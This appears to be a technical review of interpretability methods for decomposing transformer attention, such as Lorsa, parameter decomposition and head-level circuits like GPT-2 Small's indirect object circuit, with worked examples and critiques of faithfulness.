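He and colleagues developed low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with thousands of very narrow heads. Each of these units i has one vector v_i for reading from the residual stream and one vector o_i for writing to it. Its activation at position t is a single number:

$$z_t^i = \sum_{s \le t} A^{g(i)}_{ts}\,(x_s \cdot v_i)$$

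Here x_s is the residual-stream vector at position s, and A^{g(i)} is an attention pattern that unit i shares with the other units in its group. The layer keeps only the K largest activations at each position and adds up what those units write:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_t^i \, o_i$$

Suppose a unit's value is 4 at an earlier "you" and zero everywhere else. If the attention weight from a later position to "you" is 0.5, the unit's activation at that later position is 2, and it adds 2o_i to the layer's output if it is among the top K. Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the Lorsa layer and the original layer on the same text.

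He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, using 800 million tokens of text for each:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million, 18 million | 64 million, 512 million |

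In the Pythia version, 64 units share each QK circuit, so each group is almost the same as an ordinary 64-dimensional head, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The difference is the top-K rule, which acts on each dimension separately. We can mix an ordinary head's value dimensions freely, but mixing them here would change which ones the rule keeps. As a result, training tends to align each unit with something that occurs on its own.

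### How accurate and readable are the units?

In a comparison of training methods, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Its error is generally higher than that of a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. He et al. point out that the autoencoder has an easier task, because it reconstructs its own input, while Lorsa has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input.

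The two methods tend to fail on the same tokens, and their errors point in similar directions. Both may miss the same rare features, or the same structure that doesn't consist of sparse directions.

Most Lorsa units were inactive, so far fewer units were working than the table suggests. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, because attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space. Starting each group of units inside the part used by one original head sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and lowered the error.

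To measure how readable the units are, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of each unit from eight texts that activated it strongly. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on four strongly activating texts and four random ones. Across 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three and about the same in 15. Scores for both methods fell in later layers. The test barely measures weak activations, so a second role could go unnoticed there.

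Many of the units are narrower versions of known heads. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found units for acronyms, succession and copy suppression, as well as separate induction units for last names, Italian text and the word "you". The "you" unit matches the current token, such as "thank" or "with", to an earlier "you" that followed the same token, and raises the probability of another "you". He and colleagues later reported induction units that match characters instead of whole tokens.

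Other units combine to identify a number. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other units do the same for 62.

Even these one-dimensional units don't always have one simple description. One of the units for 62 is active in additions when the second number ends in 2, in subtractions when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplications when the second number is 2 or 12.

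### How many original heads does a unit come from?

He and colleagues write that about 25% of their units are spread across several original heads, but their detailed results give about half. They calculated these results for all the units in Pythia-160M by expressing each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa units' outputs:

$$o^h_{\text{head}} \approx \sum_i c_{hi}\, z^i o_i$$

The coefficient c_hi is the contribution of head h to unit i. The heads' outputs add up to nearly the same vector as the units' outputs, so the heads' contributions to each unit add up to about one.

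Suppose two units write (2, 0) and (1, 1), while head A writes (2, 0.5) and head B writes (1, 0.5). Head A's output is 0.75 times the first unit's output plus 0.5 times the second's. Head B's is 0.25 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. So 75% of the first unit comes from head A and 25% from head B, and the second unit comes equally from both.

He and colleagues averaged the contributions over more than a million tokens, then counted the fewest original heads needed to exceed 90% of each unit:

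| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

By this rule, about half of the units span several heads. He and colleagues don't explain the 25% figure, which could refer to the units that need exactly two heads or to those that need at least three. The counts also depend on the threshold. Both units in the example above need two heads at 90%, but the first would need only one at 70%.

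Neither figure measures attention superposition in the strict sense, because a unit may span two heads just because their attention patterns are similar.

The averages can also hide merged behaviours. A unit that comes entirely from head A in half of its texts and entirely from head B in the other half would appear to come equally from both. The "you" unit draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, although 5.0 has a much larger overall effect on induction (4.00 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.62). To show that the two heads cooperate on "you", researchers would need to look at their contributions one text at a time.

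### A replacement layer that chooses its own ranks

Lorsa gives every unit a one-dimensional output. Jermyn and colleagues first tried a more flexible design, the attention replacement layer. They trained a wide layer with many heads to reproduce the output of an existing layer. A penalty encouraged each new head to have low-rank QK and OV circuits, but the number of dimensions each circuit used was learned during training.

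The penalty for each head was

$$\left( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm ‖W‖_* is the sum of the singular values of W, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. Keeping this sum small favours matrices that act along few directions.

Jermyn and colleagues wanted a penalty that would separate independent skip-trigrams but keep induction in one piece. We can see why this one does both by supposing that every singular value is 1 and ignoring the softmax. With β = 0.75, the totals are:

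| Behaviour | One head | Separate rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent skip-trigrams | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Induction with four matching directions and four directions moved | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 16 × 1 = 16 |

Each skip-trigram needs only its own match and output, so four small heads are enough. In induction, every match must be able to move every kind of information, so splitting it completely takes 4 × 4 heads. Separating the skip-trigrams would have no advantage at β = ½, nor would keeping induction together at β = 1.

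Some heads in the trained layers implemented particular skip-trigrams and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this was most likely because they hadn't optimised the training well. They also had difficulty scaling the method efficiently to many heads, and they had many penalties and settings to choose from, with no clear measure of which produced better units. They concluded that the approach could probably work, though not easily, and moved on to narrower experiments.

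The penalty's favourable properties are theoretical, so we can't tell from the stalled attempt whether real layers divide neatly into units of different ranks. For now, Lorsa's fixed rank is more a practical choice than a finding about attention.

### Breaking up the attention pattern itself

Jermyn and colleagues then tried to explain why heads attend where they do, using a method they called QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's query vectors into query features, and another turns its key vectors into key features. With M features on each side, there are M² possible pairs, which would be far too many to read. The method allows only the pairs with the same number to interact:

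$$S_{ts} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i(t)\, k_i(s), \qquad \hat{A} = \mathrm{softmax}(S)$$

For example, if feature 7 represents surnames, q_7 is active at the current surname and k_7 is active at the position the head should attend to. Training compares the reconstructed pattern Â with the head's real pattern and penalises having many active features.

This is useful only if far fewer than d_head features are active, because a head's score is already a sum of d_head products, one for each dimension of its query and key. Using rank-one features, the simplest kind, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 with so few active.

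About a thousand induction features contributed nearly everything. When the researchers studied one head at a time, the other features were mostly dead. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together and allowed positive and negative contributions, the other features stayed active but cancelled one another out, with about half raising the attention scores and half lowering them. Adding features didn't reduce the error at a given level of sparsity, although it normally does in an autoencoder.

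They suspected that rank-one features can't describe attention patterns compactly, and began to use features with several dimensions on each side. Induction shows why one dimension may not be enough. A head has to match hundreds of tokens with "previous token" features for the same tokens, and with rank-one features each match needs its own pair of features, whereas a single matrix could express the general rule.

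Kamath and colleagues later used a feature expansion, which doesn't require training a new model of the pattern but can contain many feature pairs.

### Where does the attention pattern come from?

Luger and colleagues compare three methods that describe an attention layer's output as a sparse sum of single directions. Attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all have this in common, but they treat attention patterns differently. The other two methods in this table aim at different parts of the problem:

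| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What one unit moves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The original heads, before the autoencoder sees their output | One direction |
| Multi-token transcoder | A learned mixture of the original heads' patterns | One direction |
| Lorsa | New QK circuits, each shared by a group of units | One direction |
| Attention replacement layer | New QK circuits, one for each new head | Several directions, if needed |
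| QK diagonalization | A reconstruction of the original patterns from pairs of features | Nothing |

An attention-output autoencoder is the easiest of these to train, because it needs the activations from only one position at a time. But it doesn't tie each feature to particular heads, so different heads can produce the same feature on different texts. Jermyn and colleagues also added these features to graphs that trace a model's computation. The graphs became only moderately easier to interpret, since researchers could often have guessed the attention features from the MLP features already in the graphs.

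If a head attends to the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a multi-token transcoder can show which information about that answer moves, but not what makes the head attend to that answer.

Lorsa computes its own attention patterns from queries and keys, so researchers can remove a feature from the queries and measure how much a unit's attention changes. This explains where the Lorsa unit attends, but it may not explain the original heads.

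### How many dimensions does one unit need?

Luger and colleagues object that one-dimensional outputs split up behaviours that make more sense whole. A head that copies any word needs many output directions, so Lorsa has to divide copying among many units, and the same is true of succession. In Pythia-160M, for example, there are separate induction units for last names, abbreviations, Italian and particular words. Layer 6 alone has at least three units labelled "abbreviations in parentheses".

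Grouping the units that share a QK circuit won't necessarily reassemble a behaviour that was split across units. He and colleagues found that such units often have related but distinct functions, but that some groups have no clear connection in meaning. Sharing is also partly a way to save parameters. Their research group's documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, gives an example for Qwen3-1.7B with 65,536 units and only 16 QK circuits. Each circuit would be shared by 4,096 units, which are unlikely to all be parts of one behaviour.

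Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features with nearly the same attention pattern and found that the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with large groups rarer than small ones. The pattern held when they varied the number of groups over many orders of magnitude, and when they repeated the analysis on an autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers. They found no division into two sizes, which would have let researchers use one-dimensional units for skip-trigrams and wide units for copying.

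However, a large group may contain several behaviours rather than one wide one. A polysemantic head can attend to years in some texts and line breaks in others, and move different information in each case. If the resulting transcoder features all draw on that head alone, they will end up in the same group. So the power law is good evidence against a simple division into two types of feature group, but weaker evidence about the rank of individual behaviours. Jermyn and colleagues suggest training transcoders whose features have a range of dimensions.

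The evidence that units need several dimensions is stronger on the QK side. He et al. gave Lorsa narrower QK circuits in Pythia-160M. They kept the number of parameters constant, so halving the width of each circuit doubled the number of circuits. The error still rose sharply when the width fell below the original 64 dimensions. It also rose when Lorsa had fewer QK circuits than the original layer had heads.

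This fits with the difficulties of QK diagonalization, but it doesn't show that every behaviour needs 64 dimensions. The error is an average over all the behaviours in a layer, and a few behaviours that need wide QK circuits could account for much of it.

Luger and colleagues doubt that a sum of heads with d_head = 1 could approximate every real head well. They suggest that most units might need two to six dimensions, which researchers can still examine, though some might need nearly as many as a whole head. In their view, a good decomposition would probably split the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 into three units but keep the answer selection head as one high-rank unit. Lorsa could separate the line-width head's roles, but it would also break up the answer selection head.

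### Replacing attention throughout a model

Circuit Tracer, a widely used tool for tracing a model's computation through features, replaces the MLPs with a more readable approximation but keeps the original attention (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The features in its graphs can affect one another through attention heads, but the graphs don't divide those heads into smaller units.

He and colleagues first combined Lorsa with replacements for the MLPs in a two-layer transformer. They recovered a clear graph for induction, but the model was too limited to show much else. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), OpenMOSS had extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B by April 2026, under the name Complete Replacement Models. The graphs contain Lorsa units and MLP features. For each Lorsa unit, the graphs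 also show the individual features and the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users browse these units, with about 16,000 per layer and 64 active at a time. This is a considerable practical advance over a two-layer model. But the release announcement doesn't report how often the complete replacement matches Qwen3-1.7B's predictions, and errors that seem small in one layer can accumulate over many.

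Another option is to change the model instead of its description. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes most attention connections inactive. On ten graphs for simple tasks, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer connections between positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the measured attention effects. The remaining heads are easier to study and are actual parts of the sparse model, but the extra training has changed the model, and its heads may divide the work differently than before.

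### Does the same output mean the same mechanism?

A replacement can give the same output as the original layer but compute it differently. In the two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams, for example, one head always adds the answer from the current token, and the other cancels it unless [0] occurred earlier. A replacement could instead have one unit for each skip-trigram, which attends to [0] and reads the answer there. Both layers give the same output on every text in the task. But setting the value vectors at [0] to zero removes the answer in the replacement and changes nothing in the original, because the original's cancelling head moves nothing from [0].

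We might prefer the replacement's description because each unit matches one rule in the data, but it would wrongly describe how the original layer works. Training on the output alone can't rule out this mistake.

An exact match on every possible input would be much more informative. Tran, Vo and colleagues proved a uniqueness result that implies a replacement made of ordinary heads could match the layer this way only if it contained the original heads, perhaps with some split into copies that share a QK circuit. Methods that find different units therefore have to accept some error, match the layer only on certain texts, or use parts that aren't ordinary heads. Lorsa does all three, since it leaves part of the output unexplained, learns from a sample of text, and has a top-K rule.

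Lorsa's QK circuits also differ from the original ones. He et al. compared starting these circuits from random weights with starting them from weights copied from the original heads. The unexplained variance was 11.3% with random weights, 11.2% with copied weights that training could adjust, and 12.4% with copied weights held fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns something in its QK circuits that the original parameters don't contain.

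However, the original layer produced its output using only the original QK circuits. If every Lorsa unit could be active at once, copies of those circuits would be enough to reproduce that output exactly. The advantage of new attention patterns must therefore come from fitting more of the output into the 64 units that may be active at each position. The new patterns might recover real units that overlap across heads, or they might be convenient blends of separate behaviours, and we can't tell which from the difference in error.

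Lorsa's error changes by only about one percentage point when it can learn new attention patterns instead of keeping the original ones, so the output gives training fairly little information about which patterns are right. In the original Llama-3.1-8B architecture, groups of heads share the same keys. Lorsa drops this constraint, so its units can match tokens in ways that the original heads could not.

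*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for MLP replacements that would also suit attention. The standard distinguishes how accurately a replacement reproduces a layer's output from how well the whole model works with the replacement in place. It also requires a change to the replacement to have the same effect as the corresponding change to the original.

For the "you" unit, researchers could remove the feature for "previous token is 'thank'" from the residual stream at an earlier "you", then run both the original layer and its replacement on the altered vectors. If the unit describes the original mechanism, the original heads should attend less to that "you", and the original layer should write less of the unit's output direction. The test should include changes that rarely occur in ordinary text, because a replacement that has learned only a correlation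 is most likely to fail on them.

Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a few early-layer heads that researchers already understand. The line-width head would be a good test case for Lorsa. Lorsa's units should separate years, long words and line breaks, and the units for years should stop responding strongly after 1986, as the head does. That cutoff would be a particularly useful check because nobody would add it to a description of the head to make the description simpler.

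## What appears when the weights are split without regard to head boundaries?

A replacement layer has its own weights, so it can match the original layer's output while computing it differently. Parameter decomposition reduces this risk by dividing the model's existing weights into simpler pieces that add up to the originals. The division ignores the boundaries between heads, so one piece can contain weights from every head in a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and used it to study three attention behaviours in a small language model.

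### Dividing a matrix into removable pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c r_c\, w_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Piece c takes the dot product of its input with the vector r_c, multiplies w_c by the result, and adds this to the output. The remainder Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't capture, and training keeps it small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so the pieces can read overlapping directions, as features do in superposition.

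A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few pieces at each position. A second network learns to estimate how important each piece is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, VPD multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while a piece with importance 0 may stay, weaken or disappear. The model's predictions should stay the same whichever numbers are used.

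*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier method that tested only random choices of these numbers. VPD also runs an optimiser that searches for the most damaging choice.

Combinations matter because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction, so VPD has to count both as important. A method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together could discard the pair.

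Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every text, choose its weights to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark it important only there. We would learn nothing from these pieces about how the model works. VPD rules them out because leaving an unimportant piece switched on must not damage the model's output.

Two penalties shape the pieces. The first grows with the number of important pieces at each position. The second grows slightly more than proportionally with how often a piece is important, which favours splitting a piece that does unrelated jobs on different texts. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs that pieces, like heads, can be polysemantic, doing one job when the input pointed along r_c and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way.

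### Six heads, one set of pieces

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 live pieces, those important often enough to count. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position.

The attention analysis focuses on layer 1, the second of four layers. That layer has 15 live query pieces, 48 key pieces, and many more value and output pieces. Some have readable roles. For example, one key piece is active at newlines and the ends of texts, and one value piece is active at conjunctions such as "and" and "or".

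A query piece reads one direction from the residual stream and writes a vector of length 768. We can cut that vector into six slices of 128, one for each head. The same goes for key pieces. Let query piece i read along a_i and write u_i^h into head h, and let key piece j read along b_j and write k_j^h. If we leave out the remainder and the scaling factor, the score from position m to position n in head h is

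$$s^h_{mn} = \sum_i \sum_j (x_m \cdot a_i)\,(x_n \cdot b_j)\,\left(u_i^h \cdot R_{m-n}\, k_j^h\right)$$

R is the rotation from the model's rotary position encoding. The first two factors depend on the text but are the same for every head. The last factor depends on the head and the distance between the positions, but not on the text. All six heads therefore calculate their scores from the same 15 query numbers and 48 key numbers, and differ only in how strongly each of the 720 pairs counts at each distance.

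Suppose a query piece has an activation of 2 and a key piece one token earlier has an activation of 3. If their interaction at that distance is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's.

VPD splits an attention score into matches between a query and a key, as does the expansion that Kamath and colleagues used. But VPD's matches come from parts of the weights that a researcher can remove from the model.

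### Attention to recent tokens

Head 1 of this layer is the model's clearest previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, but less strongly.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this previous-token behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, which are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions respectively. Although the pair is nearly always active, it can still select the previous token because its contribution changes with the distance between tokens. In most of the heads, the interaction is strongest for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones.

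Suppose the pair adds 3 to the score of the previous token, 1 to the token before that, and 0 to eight others. Softmax then gives the previous token about 65% of the attention and the one before it about 9%. Adding the same amount to all ten scores would not change these percentages, so only the variation with distance matters.

When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it. Removing any other query piece barely changed average attention. This ablation isn't specific to one behaviour, because the piece also takes part in attention to punctuation. They supported the claim better with a narrower intervention, in which they subtracted only this pair's contribution from the scores on example texts. This destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

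They also asked whether the heads move the same information. For each pair of heads, they compared the directions that the two OV circuits read, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The measure is 1 if the heads read the same directions equally strongly and 0 if they read entirely separate ones. Without the weighting, two random heads of this size would score about 0.14. They calculated the baseline for the weighted measure by simulation.

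The directions the heads read from overlapped about as much as chance predicts or slightly less, and the directions they wrote to overlapped about as much or slightly more. The five heads could read from up to 640 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions if their directions were entirely separate, compared with 128 for a single head.

Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. Chance-level overlap is evidence against wholesale duplication, but it doesn't show that the previous token's information is divided among the heads, because heads with unrelated functions would also overlap at chance level.

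### Attention to boundaries

The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets, newlines and a few common words such as "the" and "and". This key piece is important at 16% of positions. Together, the two direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at a different range in each head:

| Head | Effect on attention to boundary tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | Attention to boundaries a few tokens back |
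| 1 | More attention from a boundary token to itself |
| 2 | Slight attention, only in the very recent past |
| 3 | Attention to a smaller set of boundaries, usually at short range |
| 4 | Attention to boundaries many tokens back |

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a model could use this information to close brackets or to continue a list with the right kind of bullet, but they did not trace how later layers use it.

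The heads again read largely different directions, but they share some of the most important ones. Two value pieces are among the five that each of the six heads reads most strongly. One is for punctuation and symbols, and the other separates function words from content words. Some of the information about boundaries may therefore pass through several heads at once.

Whether this is one behaviour or several depends on the description. "Attend to earlier boundaries" covers all six heads, and one pair of pieces supports that description. But "attend to boundaries many tokens back" also clearly describes what the pair does in head 4, and someone could discover it without looking at the other heads. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar arrangement for line breaks, with each head having its own offset. The evidence here is weaker than for recent tokens because it comes from inspecting the pair's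 contributions on example texts, without a comparable ablation.

### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour occurs only at certain words. One query piece is active at most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but it is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". In "he was excited", it is active at "was", but removing it makes no difference.

Two key pieces interact strongly with this query piece. One is active at "it", while the other is most active at "there" and also at "here" and "it". If neither is active earlier in the text, the query piece has nothing to direct attention to, so it has no effect. An ordinary measure of activation would not show this, because the query piece is just as active in those cases.

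The two matches overlap but are not the same. In "make it probable", the piece for "it" draws attention to "it", but the piece for "there" does not. The match for "it" can also mistakenly link distant words. A verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in a much earlier sentence, as if the query piece and the "it" piece together crudely detected an "it" followed at some point by a linking verb.

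These interactions are strongest in head 3, much weaker in head 5, and negligible in the other four heads. So the behaviour is spread over two heads, but head 3 alone accounts for most of the attention effect.

### Does it matter that a piece spans several heads?

Each VPD piece has a slice in all six heads by construction, and neither penalty favours leaving a slice empty. Weight in several heads is therefore only weak evidence that those heads share a computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues recognise. A slice may have no effect if it matches nothing in that head's keys.

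The amount of weight in each head is also partly arbitrary. We could double a head's query weights and halve its key weights without changing its attention pattern. Every query piece would then appear to shift towards that head, and every key piece away from it. The products in the score formula would stay the same, so they are a better guide to where a piece acts than the weights are.

A more serious problem is that VPD may merge separate mechanisms. Suppose two heads each attend to the previous token by their own rule, and both rules read a direction that is present at every token. One rank-one piece can hold the query weights for both. Over 1,000 positions, that piece would count as important 1,000 times, whereas two separate pieces would count 2,000 times in total, so the first penalty is lower when they are merged.

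If each rule mattered on a different half of the text, the count would be 1,000 either way. The second penalty would then be lower for separate pieces, because it multiplies each piece's count by the logarithm of that count. With base-2 logarithms, the total would be about 9,970 for one merged piece and 8,970 for two separate ones. Separating rules therefore lowers VPD's penalty when they apply at different times, but not when they apply all the time.

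A commenter in the online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues expected the same difficulty. They guessed that the method would have trouble separating circuits in one layer if the model uses them at every position, but that the task would be much more manageable if the circuits were sometimes inactive.

A piece in the pair for recent tokens may contain the previous-token weights of several heads. Removing it would then weaken all those heads, even if each worked independently. The ablation confirms that the piece controls attention to recent tokens across the layer, but it doesn't establish that the heads cooperate or that the model depends on their cooperation.

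The weight of the piece for linking verbs is concentrated in heads 3 and 5 and is negligible elsewhere, so VPD doesn't automatically spread every piece evenly across heads. To test the other pieces, researchers could remove one head's slice of a piece at a time and measure the effect on the model's predictions. They could also train a version in which each piece may use only one head, as Jermyn and colleagues did with transcoder features, and see how many more pieces the model needs.

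None of the three behaviours establishes attention superposition in the strict sense, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe them only as distributed. The layer has more live query pieces than heads, but pieces don't match behaviours one to one, since one query piece serves two of the three behaviours. A single head also has enough dimensions to hold many pieces.

### How faithful are the pieces?

The model's prediction error is 2.72 when all the pieces are kept and the remainder is removed, almost the same as the original 2.71. It rises to 2.94 when only the pieces with nonzero importance are kept at each position. The original model reached that level after about 12% of its training, so the important pieces account for much of what the model does but leave out a substantial part of what it learned later.

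VPD aims for a decomposition in which any combination of unimportant pieces can be removed without damaging the model, but this one falls well short of that. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the optimiser different numbers of steps to find a damaging combination. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the removals found after 160 steps make the predictions far worse than a uniform guess.

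Requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. If many inactive circuits each add a little random noise, an optimiser can keep the noise that pushes a prediction in one direction and remove the rest, which no ordinary ablation would do. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. For now, a low importance score doesn't prove that a piece plays no part in a behaviour.

The pieces also vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the vectors that pieces read or write and 0.28 for whole pieces, compared with 0.01 for whole pieces before training. The number of live pieces was much more stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 across runs in which the number of available pieces grew eightfold. Bushnaq and colleagues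 suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, the claim that one pair of pieces controls recent attention in most heads would be stronger if it held in several runs.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's weights into pieces to study a known circuit for sentences about who handed something to whom. In head 11.10, which lowers the probability of a name, query pieces for prepositions and verbs matched a key piece for names, and ablating these pieces shifted the head's attention as expected. The analysis still follows the pieces through individual heads. Some pieces were too broad to distinguish "John" from "Mary", and only a few of the many similar pieces for tokens that follow a name mattered.

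### Tests with known mechanisms

In a toy model, researchers can compare the pieces with a known mechanism. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) does this for induction in a two-layer model, using the earlier method with random removals. The first layer performs the previous-token step and the second performs the induction step.

The decomposition found one piece in each query and key matrix, and that piece was important almost only at the positions where the mechanism requires it. The first value matrix also had one piece, while the second had 11, about five of which were important at a time. This fits the mechanism, because the second layer has to move the identity of an arbitrary token. The result is good, but the toy model has only one behaviour, so this test can't show whether the method separates behaviours that share heads.

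*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a form of parameter decomposition that covers only the parts of a model needed for chosen data and leaves everything else in a remainder. The method did worse on a toy model with redundant mechanisms, where it missed many attention pieces and their equivalents turned up in the remainder.

A saturated softmax is one possible cause. Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the right token, and ten other tokens have a score of 0. The right token gets almost all the attention with both mechanisms, and still gets more than 99.9% with only one. The decomposition can therefore mark only one mechanism as important, since removing the other hardly changes its predictions.

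When two heads duplicate a behaviour, VPD may combine them in one piece if they read the same direction, but it may keep one and lose the other if they read different directions. Losing one makes a distributed behaviour look more local than it is. The paper gives preliminary evidence of such losses in a real model on CSS code, but not on code that uses two Python libraries.

Researchers could test for both errors at once by building a toy layer in which some heads read the same direction for separate purposes and others duplicate a behaviour by reading different directions. They would know in advance which pieces should span several heads, and could check whether VPD finds them.

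## What can go wrong in a circuit drawn head by head?

A head-level circuit is a claim that a particular set of heads, connected in a particular way, accounts for most of what a model does on a task. To find one, researchers usually choose a set of prompts and a score for the right answer. They then ablate or patch the heads one at a time and keep those that change the score by more than a threshold. This procedure can go wrong when a head has several roles or several heads share a behaviour. Its results also depend on the prompts and the type of ablation.

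### The indirect object identification circuit

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. The paper scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

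The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching. This method replaces a head's output with the same head's output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the model. This lets researchers measure a head's effect on one later head separately from its other effects.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last position, where name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it. Previous-token and induction heads help detect the repeated name. Negative name movers lower the logits of names, and backup name movers take over if the ordinary ones fail.

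To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with averages. The logit difference changed by 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score. Researchers call this kind of measure faithfulness.

### Labels from one task

A label that fits a head on one task may describe it badly on others. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers make the model less confident in the names it predicts, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later showed that one of them, head 10.7, suppresses repeated words of all kinds.

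A head's label from a broad test can also misdescribe its role in a narrow task. The induction heads in this circuit pass the usual test on random tokens, but here they mainly supply later heads with the position of the first "John" rather than predict the next token. Wang and colleagues showed this by patching in outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads from other sentences. Patches that changed the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while patches that changed the repeated name but kept its position reduced it by less than 8% as much.

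Heads with the same label can have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a similar head in GPT-2 Medium that attends only to the repeated name and lowers the score of the wrong answer. That head contributes more to the task than any other.

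### Ablation removes every role at once

Ablating a head that has several roles removes all of them, so a researcher can attribute the damage to the loss of the wrong one. The line-width head that Luger and colleagues examined also handles years and split words. Suppose a researcher ablates it on wrapped text about the eighteenth century and measures the loss on every token. Part of the increase in loss will come from years and split words, but the researcher may attribute all of it to line breaking. Measuring only the probability of line breaks would avoid most of this mistake but leave the other damage unrecorded.

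Researchers can separate some of a head's roles by choosing what replaces its output. Suppose a head attends to the right name and adds 2 to its logit. In a second role, the head adds 3 to the logits of all names because a name should come next. Zero ablation lowers the right name's logit by 5. Replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with random names keeps the 3 and removes only about 2. Wang and colleagues used averages of this kind, taken over sentences with the same template, to preserve grammatical information. However, an average can't preserve a second role whose output varies from prompt to prompt.

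Ablation can also make a head seem less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspect the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The 5% measures what the model loses after the backup heads compensate, so it understates what the name movers contribute when they are working.

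### Behaviours below the threshold

Suppose four heads each add 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, and a researcher keeps only heads whose ablation lowers that logit by at least 0.6. The circuit then leaves out all four heads and their combined contribution of 2 logits. A single head that added all 2 would pass, and so would an unrelated head that added 0.7. The threshold therefore favours behaviours concentrated in one head.

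A circuit with this error could still have a good faithfulness score. If the heads in the circuit contribute 10 of the 12 logits, the circuit recovers 83%. The 13% missing from the indirect object circuit could likewise come from one omitted head or from many small contributions.

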